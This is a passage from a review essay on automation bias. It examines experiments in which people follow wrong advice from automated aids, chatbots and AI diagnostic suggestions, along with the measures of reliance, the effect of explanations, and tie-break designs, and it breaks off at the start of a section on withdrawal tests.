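Students who had seen the aid fail followed its wrong advice 5% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had not. The number of consecutive correct diagnoses made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. These results rest on eleven errors, and with one more error among the students who had seen a failure, the main comparison would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold. The difference is more believable because an earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues, using the same kind of simulation, had a similar result, and because students who had seen a failure went on to check 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for the others. They kept checking even as the aid worked properly again and their trust in it slowly recovered.

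If a single visible failure can cut the rate of following advice from 20% to 5%, then in a test with planted mistakes, only the first item with wrong advice shows how a candidate normally behaves. Skitka's students, however, received six wrong directives and still followed most of them. The difference may be due to feedback. In the life-support task, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon learned that the aid's advice was wrong. Skitka describes no such signal during the flights.

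Spelling checkers resemble the flights in this respect. Galletta and colleagues noted that an error the checker misses does not show up on the screen, so a writer may never hear about it unless a reader complains. People can therefore use a checker for years with very little experience of its failures.

### Going back to manual control

All the students in the first life-support experiment worked without an aid in the first and last blocks, so the researchers could see how three blocks of assistance had affected the students' own skills. The three aided groups used different versions of the aid: one only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions itself once the student confirmed.

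All three groups of students diagnosed faults faster in the last block than in the first, probably because of practice, and about as accurately. Students who had carried out the actions themselves also got better at keeping the oxygen level in its target range by hand, but students whose aid had done this for them got slightly worse.

That last group had looked the most capable while the aid was on. During a fault their oxygen level was out of range for 103 seconds on average, compared with about 140 seconds in the other two groups. Yet they were the only group that failed to improve at controlling the level by hand. The students' skills seem to have depended on which part of the work they kept doing. Most of them practised diagnosis by checking the aid's diagnoses, but the last group had no reason to practise the repairs.

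The effect was weak, and the researchers lost some of the data because of technical faults. The effect appeared after only two hours of assistance. Manzey and colleagues think their experiment may understate what happens in real control rooms, where operators work with an aid for months or years before they have to manage without it.

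## Experiments in which an AI gives wrong advice

A chatbot will answer almost any question, and its explanations read just as smoothly when they are wrong. To study how people respond to such errors, researchers decide in advance which advice will be wrong. Ideally, they choose at random, so that the wrong advice does not fall mainly on the hardest questions, and they have some people answer without advice. They can then compare people's accuracy with right advice, wrong advice and no advice.

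The no-advice baseline limits how much advice can change accuracy. People who would answer 46% of the questions correctly without advice can gain at most 54 percentage points from correct advice and lose at most 46 from wrong advice.

### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School, reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people immediately think it costs ten.

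The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could use a chatbot shown beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, always with a short, confident explanation.

People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who could consult the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong, a loss of 14 points (15 in the abstract). These averages include the nearly half of questions on which people never consulted the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

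Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But the chatbot probably changed people's answers less often than the 80% follow rate suggests. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong, and many of those were presumably the same tempting answers that the chatbot gave. If people who ignored the chatbot on a question did as well as people who had none, then those who consulted it and got a wrong answer were right about 19% of the time, compared with 46% for people working alone. The wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so they lost roughly six in ten of the answers they would otherwise have got right. On most of the other questions where they accepted a wrong answer, they would have been wrong anyway.

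Because this experiment measured unaided ability directly, we can also use its figures to check the subtraction method described earlier. The method would estimate unaided ability at 52%, six points too high, much like its overestimate in Skitka's gauge-watching experiment.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who did not. Some of that 12-point difference was justified, but their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about 5 points higher (51% compared with 46%). People who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every question, and they were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Although a rating ten points higher went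 with 22% better odds of being correct, an examiner would learn little from such ratings about which answers came from bad advice.

### What the puzzles themselves measure

The Cognitive Reflection Test uses puzzles that need only simple arithmetic to measure people's tendency to check an answer that comes easily. Someone who accepts the wrong answer "ten cents" from a chatbot has failed to check in the way the test is meant to detect. So the experiment does not cleanly separate reliance on a tool from the trait being tested, whereas an experiment on vocabulary or geography might.

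This makes it harder to tell from the results who resists bad advice. People with higher scores on a short intelligence test did better when the chatbot was wrong, and so did people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. But both groups would probably do better on these puzzles without a chatbot too. A somewhat better measure of resistance is how often people followed wrong advice after asking for advice. In the first experiment, people with higher test scores followed it less often, but those who enjoy effortful thinking did not reliably do so. In the second, neither trait predicted how often people followed the chatbot.

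In both experiments, participants who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice. But they rated their trust after the puzzles, so following the advice may have influenced their ratings.

The wrong answers were also unusually persuasive. Many people already thought the ball cost ten cents, so the chatbot confirmed their guess, whereas an answer of forty cents would fool few people. Some grammar-checking mistakes are similar, since "he met my brother and I" sounds correct to many writers. Other mistakes, such as a wrong date for a treaty, do not match any intuition the reader already has, so the 80% figure may not apply to them.

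The experiments also cannot show how much thought people put into an answer. Across all three, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, even if the person had worked through the puzzle, arrived at ten cents and then found that the chatbot agreed.

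### Deadlines, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on every question except one, which was randomly placed and served as the baseline. Roughly half had only 30 seconds for each question. The deadline cut accuracy on the baseline question from 46.9% to 32.6%. The deadline did not make people turn to the chatbot more often, and it had no reliable effect on how well they distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

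Shaw and Nave looked separately at the 315 people who consulted the chatbot at least twice. These people got 80.0% correct without a deadline and 71.3% with one when the chatbot's advice was right, and 20.4% and 12.1% when it was wrong. Hurried people with correct advice did much better than unhurried people working alone, so on a timed exam a good tool could hide slow work as well as missing knowledge. The researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which probably explains part of the drop under a deadline, since typing a question to a chatbot takes time.

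The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. The rest received neither the bonuses nor the feedback.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without bonuses and feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
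| With bonuses and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People with bonuses and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the right ones. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces cognitive surrender but does not eliminate it.

A less optimistic possibility is that people rejected more bad advice mainly because they were solving more of the puzzles, rather than because they had become warier of the chatbot. Bonuses and feedback raised accuracy by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong, but by 22 points when there was no chatbot. In both groups, accuracy was a little under 30% lower with wrong advice than with no chatbot. These proportions are rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

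The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. The feedback would soon have revealed that the chatbot was often wrong, much as a warning light in the life-support simulation revealed that the aid was faulty.

### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Expertise might protect people from wrong advice better than a 20-cent bonus does. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

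| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists scored within three points of one another, so a test using an accurate AI would have shown almost no difference between beginners and veterans. The difference appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then got fewer than half of the images right.

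Because every image came with a suggestion, the experiment has no baseline to show whether the twelve images with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest. If they were not, the subtraction method implies that the least experienced group followed the suggestions on about 60% of images and the most experienced on about 37%. Both figures are imprecise because only 27 people were divided among three groups.

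In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which included evaluating a chatbot's output critically. One group could see correct advice on every case, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group averaged about 85% and the second about 73%. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the overall gap of 12 points implies a loss of about 24 points on the other three.

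The doctors' training therefore did not fully protect them. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it can only compare the effects of wrong advice with those of right advice. Sánchez (2026) covers both the mammography experiment and a trial of doctors with this kind of training in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Sánchez says the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which cannot establish how large or lasting the effects are. The evidence of benefit is stronger. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand. Doctors who can be misled by an AI's mistakes can still do better with it overall if the mistakes are rare enough.

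### The effort of saying no

Accepting a suggestion usually finishes the task, while a person who rejects one may have to find a better answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the annotation experiment with 2,784 participants mentioned at the start, tested whether this extra work matters. Its full results are less discouraging than the earlier summary.

Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had read the greenhouse gas emissions correctly. The researchers had written the "AI" suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same material. To reject a suggestion, some participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right value.

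Participants who had to type a value rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more mistakes but also wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject suggestions without making them worse at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. Comparing the groups only on the mistakes they accepted would have made one look more gullible, even though the difference came from the form they had to fill in.

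How often people caught a mistake depended heavily on its type:

- Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits.
- They caught about 77% of cases in which the AI had taken a number from the wrong year or category.
- They caught only 31% of cases in which they had to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

The researchers had explained these rules in a tutorial and printed them on every screen. Participants therefore had access to the evidence against the AI, so accepting these mistakes could count as automation bias under the definition given earlier, but it could equally reflect a lack of skill. In one table the suggestion was correct, but only people who understood two different ways of reporting emissions from electricity could see why, and 21% of participants accepted it. The rest can't have been deferring to the AI in that case. The experiment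 had no group without suggestions, so its results don't show how many of the missed rule violations people would have missed anyway.

Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This had no meaningful effect on how people treated the remaining seven suggestions. Unlike the life-support students, the annotators received no feedback when they accepted a mistake. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either. These results suggest that the feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment may have mattered more than the money, although the tasks and payments were quite different.

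Nearly half of the annotators had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task, so their answers could not have been a reaction to it. The more favourable their attitudes, the more of the AI's mistakes they accepted and the lower their accuracy. The sceptics wrongly rejected more correct suggestions, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. If the tool had been right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could easily have made them less accurate than the annotators who favoured AI.

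### Warnings and responsibility

Organisations often try to prevent overreliance by telling staff that the software makes mistakes, or that the final decision is theirs. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tried both with 93 people, mostly students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants chose the five best of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose degree title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

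One group received only basic instructions. A second group also learned that similar systems had made errors and that checking all relevant information was essential. A third learned that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

The warning increased some kinds of checking. On the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. But the warned group chose no better, picking 4.39 of the five right applicants on the first job compared with the basic group's 4.10, a difference that could easily be chance. On the second job, the basic group did slightly better. The warned group still rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. Telling people that they were responsible had no significant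 effect on their checking or their choices.

The task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. This does not prove that the extra checking caused the better choices, because more able or conscientious people may both check more and choose better.

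The responsibility result is also not decisive. Participants in any experiment expect someone to judge their work, so the group with basic instructions may have felt responsible too. Kupfer and colleagues point out that Skitka's team had earlier reduced errors in simulated flights by making people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Being accountable for a particular result may have more effect than reading that the law holds you responsible.

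### Cases where people resisted

In some experiments, people have followed bad advice much less often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

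In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues report that participants were far more likely to reject correct advice, doing so in about 45% of rounds in both groups. On these numbers, people's main problem would be relying too little on AI.

Both figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, they estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. These rates are about twice the headline figures, though the cadets still did much better than the public.

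The 45% figure has a different problem. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, so people who were right from the start seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, 45% of all rounds is nearly all of the rounds with correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The figure does not establish that people rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice.

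A trial that Sánchez describes is better evidence that people can rely on AI too little. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access missed most of the available benefit. They may have distrusted good answers or not known how to ask for them.

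*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many experiments exaggerate automation bias because of the people who take part. Among the studies it covers, which test AI systems that explain their output, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the studies that found it recruited workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. In studies where experts did something close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The survey's counts are approximate, since its categories add up to ten studies with automation bias instead of nine. They also give small studies the same weight as large ones.

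### Why the results vary so widely

The rates differ partly because researchers count different things. Shaw and Nave's 80% is the share of wrong answers that people adopted after choosing to ask for help, including answers they would have reached anyway. The 18% for the public in the aircraft experiment includes only people who changed their answer, and everyone received the advice whether or not they wanted it.

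It is fairer to compare how often wrong advice led people to a wrong answer when they would otherwise have been right. For people who consulted the chatbot, that was roughly six in ten. In practice rounds, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice turned about a third of the public's right answers into wrong ones, and about a ninth of the cadets'. These are rough estimates, since the practice rounds had no time limit, but the gap between the experiments is much smaller than the one between 80% and 18%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the procedure, because participants in the aircraft experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice.

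The tool's error rate probably matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. In most of the experiments in this section, between 30% and 60% of the advice was wrong, far more than most people would tolerate from software at work. People using a better tool may therefore accept a larger share of its mistakes, but they could still end up with fewer mistakes in total. Someone who accepts 80% of the errors from a tool that is wrong once in fifty suggestions will let through fewer than two mistakes per hundred suggestions, compared with twenty for someone who accepts 40% of the errors from a tool that is wrong half the time.

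Experts may be more careful at work because the stakes are high, but these experiments hardly test this. The bonuses were small, and a bad decision could not harm any patient or job applicant. The radiologists followed many wrong suggestions even though they were used to reading mammograms, which suggests that familiarity with a task is not enough to protect people. However, they were not responsible for the women in the images, and they might have been more careful in a clinic.

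Familiarity with a subject seems to help. The most experienced radiologists withstood wrong suggestions best, and the annotators caught the errors that required no special knowledge. Familiarity lets people recognise a mistake when they look for one, and it may also make them readier to trust their own judgement over the tool's. The cadets had both advantages, since they were better than the public at identifying aircraft and more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people. Their lead remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and attitudes to AI, although five practice rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

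## Experiments that record the person's own answer first

Participants in the aircraft experiment answered before they saw any advice, and most researchers who study reliance now use this procedure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should have. Participants answered first in 20 of them.

These experiments record the person's own answer before showing the tool's advice, because agreeing with wrong advice does not prove that the person followed it. If an applicant's letter contains "he met my brother and I", she may have accepted the mistake from her grammar checker or made it herself. The problem is worst on yes/no questions, where a person and a tool that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

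Researchers took the sequence of own answer, advice and final answer from older studies of how people use advice from one another.

### Two measures of reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) derives two measures from this sequence, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The names "correction rate" and "retention rate", respectively, are easier to remember.

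correction rate = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

retention rate = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Someone who always takes the advice has a correction rate of 1 and a retention rate of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Both measures exclude items where the first answer and the advice agree, because those items don't show whether the person relied on the tool.

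Suppose Joan takes a test of 100 yes/no items. Her first answers are right on 60, and the tool's advice is right on 80. We assume that her mistakes and the tool's are independent, and that she keeps her answer whenever the tool agrees with it.

| First answer | Advice | Items | Right in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 48 | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 24 |
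| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 |

Joan's first answer is wrong on 32 questions where the advice is right, and she corrects 24 of them, a correction rate of 0.75. Her first answer is right on 12 questions where the advice is wrong, and she keeps 6 of those answers, a retention rate of 0.50. Her score rises from 60 to 78.

On the 20 items with wrong advice, her final answer matches the advice 14 times. She had already made eight of those mistakes on her own before seeing the advice, so the advice caused only six. A tester who saw only the final answers might conclude that she follows wrong advice 70% of the time.

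The first answers also measure her ability directly, at 0.60. The subtraction method described earlier, which uses only final answers, would estimate it at 0.75. Unlike that method, first answers would also distinguish Helen, who knew all the answers but often accepted suggestions without thinking, from Frank, who knew 60% of them and used the tool for the rest.

Joan would have scored 80 by copying every answer from the tool. She gained six marks by rejecting wrong advice but lost eight by rejecting right advice. Schemmer and colleagues compare these gains and losses to define when a person and a tool together do better than the tool alone. Their comparison counts every mark equally, whereas payoff-based measures can give some mistakes more weight than others.

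Researchers disagree about which of Joan's numbers to call overreliance. Ten of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the traditional definition, which counts all 14 matches. Another ten used Schemmer's measures, which count only the six answers she gave up. The remaining two used a definition by Cabitza and colleagues that compares the odds of abandoning a right answer with the odds of keeping one. For Joan that ratio is 1, because she abandoned six right answers and kept six.

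The measures can also rest on very few answers. Joan's retention rate comes from 12 items out of 100, so one different decision would move it by about eight percentage points. With a tool that was right 95% of the time, she would get wrong advice on only three of the items she had answered correctly. A candidate who got 95 items right alone would instead have few errors to correct, because the 80% tool would give her correct advice on only four items she had got wrong.

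### What the measures showed about hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on 86% of such reviews in general, but the researchers chose the experiment's sixteen reviews so that it was wrong on half. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while the others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most.

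| | Correction rate | Retention rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

People who saw only the AI's verdict switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, so they kept their first answers about 70% of the time in both cases. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% retention rate under wrong advice as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but the 29.6% correction rate suggests otherwise. A high retention rate can come from good judgement or from stubbornness, and a tester needs the correction rate to see which is more likely.

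The task was also very hard. Participants' first answers were right only about 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so many of the right ones must have been lucky guesses. Someone who drops a guess because an AI disagrees has not given up any knowledge. The retention rate on a yes/no test is therefore most informative when people usually know the answer.

### The pathologists and the 7% rate

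*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the study of pathology experts mentioned at the start, used a version of this design with a two-week gap between answers. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in the same 20 tissue images twice, first without and then with an AI's figure on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common kind of DNA test.

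In the 67 switches reported earlier, the estimate crossed the 25% line to the AI's side, 29 times for the better and 38 for the worse. Rosbach and colleagues divide those 38 by the 560 assisted estimates to get an automation bias rate of 7%. Other denominators give very different rates, as a comparison with Joan shows.

| Harmful switches as a share of | Joan | Pathology experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
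| All assisted answers | 6 of 100 (6%) | 38 of 560 (7%) |
| All switches to the advice | 6 of 30 (20%) | 38 of 67 (57%) |
| Right first answers that met wrong advice | 6 of 12 (50%) | Not reported |

A hospital can use the 7% to estimate how often it should expect such an error in a similar mix of cases. It is a poor measure of how readily experts give way, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The last row would measure that directly. If 200 right first estimates were followed by wrong advice, the experts gave way on about a fifth of them, but if only 80 were, they gave way on nearly half.

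Rosbach and colleagues point out that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%, and take this as evidence that the bias is similar across specialties. But a rate calculated over all cases also depends on how often the tool was wrong, so two studies could both find 7% even if their participants behaved quite differently.

The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with a ten-second limit it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But after the 67 switches, nine more estimates were on the wrong side of the line than before. Estimates can move closer to the truth on most images and still cross to the wrong side of the line on a few.

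Some of the 67 switches might have happened without the AI. Pathologists vary a good deal on this task, and an expert who estimates 24% could easily estimate 27% two weeks later. The experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

The same gap affects the study's evidence that seeing the AI's figure moved experts' answers towards it. When answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the first answer. Someone who first says 20%, sees 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that ignores the direction of movement and found an average of 0.51. An expert who first said 30%, saw 40% and then said 20% would score 0.33 on this variant despite having moved away from the AI's figure, so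 ordinary inconsistency in experts' answers raises the average.

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that does account for direction. In that model, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. But an expert who ignored the AI would tend to give a similar figure whenever both were close to the truth, so part of the 0.44 may not reflect the AI's influence. The AI probably did sway the experts, but how much is uncertain.

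### Does answering first change what people do?

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an answer first changes the task. A person who has worked on a problem is better prepared to notice when the advice looks wrong. She may also be reluctant to abandon her own answer, which is a form of anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer). Schemmer and colleagues suspect that anchoring explains why their participants corrected so few errors.

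Helen accepts suggestions without thinking, so a procedure that makes her think first could remove the habit the tester wants to measure.

Some designers have people answer first to reduce overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", design features that push people to think when they make a decision. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

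Some participants worked alone. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestions, with estimates of how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestions, click a button to see them, or wait 30 seconds for them, depending on the design. The figures below are for picking the right ingredient.

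| | No AI | Suggestions shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy, and on meals where the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing designs picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestions at once. The extra thought therefore seems to have made people reject some good advice too.

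The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the published comparison pools them. The experiment therefore supports the worry that answering first makes people follow recommendations less, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Testers are safest assuming that a test that records the person's own answer first understates how often that person would accept wrong suggestions in everyday use.

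The effect may also vary from person to person. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they said they enjoyed effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing cut the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically reliable. The two falls are too similar to show that forcing works better for one group. If it does, the procedure would make only some candidates look more independent than they normally are.

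A long pause, like the one in the pathology study, makes people less likely to cling to their first answers, but it also gives them time to change their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting a person's unaided answer from data on people who did the same items without advice. This doesn't disturb the person's behaviour, but the prediction will sometimes be wrong for an individual, so the method suits research on groups better than a test that decides whether someone gets a job.

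### When explanations help

A tool that explains its recommendations can help people catch its mistakes if they know enough to check its reasoning. A grammar checker might explain a correction by adding that "between" takes an object pronoun. An applicant who knows what an object pronoun is can use this to check the correction, but one who doesn't just gets another reason to trust the checker.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not improve their performance beyond the gains from the recommendations alone.

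Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a better result with a task in which explanations make checking easy. Participants worked out which exit a maze led to, with an AI suggesting one. Solving a large maze takes effort, but following a marked route takes very little. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary of the five studies, explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more often when good performance paid more. This fits the trade-off between effort and risk described earlier.

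When an AI marks a route through a maze, anyone can check it by seeing whether it runs into a wall. Highlighted words in a hotel review don't let people check whether the review is fake, because a genuine review can contain all the words typical of fakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which reviews the conflicting experiments, found that explanations like this highlighting, which show what influenced the AI, rarely help people tell good advice from bad. Many studies even found that explanations made people worse at it.

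Recording people's own answers first lets researchers measure how well people accept good advice separately from how well they reject bad advice. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting raised the correction rate by nine points, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and left the retention rate about the same. The explanations may therefore have persuaded people to accept good advice without helping them reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations similarly raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

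Casolin and colleagues found no benefit from explanations in an experiment with 274 people. They compared advice that had no explanation with advice accompanied by highlighted features, similar examples, or both. Participants who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand.

Whether people look at the evidence itself may matter more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more reported relying more on the AI, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI. The correlations were small, and they cannot show whether reading the evidence made people sceptical or whether people who were already sceptical chose to read it.

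### Combining independent judgements

An organisation could stop showing people AI advice if they are poor at telling right advice from wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, also judging without the AI's influence, breaks the tie.

The tie-break procedure was tested on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. It was more accurate than showing people the advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were right 51% of the time, so a tie-breaker was practically guessing and could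 not reliably settle a disagreement.

The procedure did better mainly because people underuse good advice. When the AI was right and the person's own judgement differed, people who saw the advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The procedure accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right on 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

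The 47% also casts doubt on the assumption in Joan's example that people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If they were unrelated, tie-breakers should have done about as well on the cases the AI got wrong as on the cases it got right. They did far worse when the AI was wrong, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone. A real candidate will probably start with fewer than Joan's 12 right answers on cases where the AI is wrong, which makes the candidate's retention rate harder to estimate.

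As a rough illustration, if Joan took advice as people in these datasets did, she would correct 34% of her correctable errors, keep 80% of her threatened answers and score about 68 instead of 78. With a tie-breaker who matched her ability and made independent mistakes, the procedure would score about 74. Copying the tool would still score 80, so the procedure is most attractive where a person must be involved in the decision for legal or ethical reasons.

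A second person costs money, and the procedure needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Part of its advantage must come from that extra person, whom the usual arrangement does without. People gained from the procedure when the tie-breaker was an average or strong performer, but with a weak one they would have done better to take the AI's advice directly. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for this role. They calculated all these results by pairing answers that people had given separately, so nobody knew they were settling a disagreement. Real tie-breakers might take more care, or might guess which answer came from the AI.

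This arrangement is useful to testers because the AI does not influence anyone's judgements, so an organisation that used it would build up a record of unaided ability during ordinary work. The record would not measure reliance, since nobody sees any advice to rely on. Berger and colleagues also hope that people who keep making their own decisions will retain their skills, but their data cannot test this because they did not follow anyone over time.

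## Experiments that take the tool away

A withdrawal test cannot show by itself whether a tool helped or harmed people's learning. Suppose a student scores 50% on a grammar test, practises for a month with a checker, and then scores 60% without it. She has improved, but she might have reached 70% if she had practised without the checker. To see how the checker affects learning, researchers need a comparison group of similar students who do the same practice without it. They also need to decide at random who gets the checker, because students who choose to use one may be weaker or keener writers than those who don't.

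### Maths practice with a chatbot

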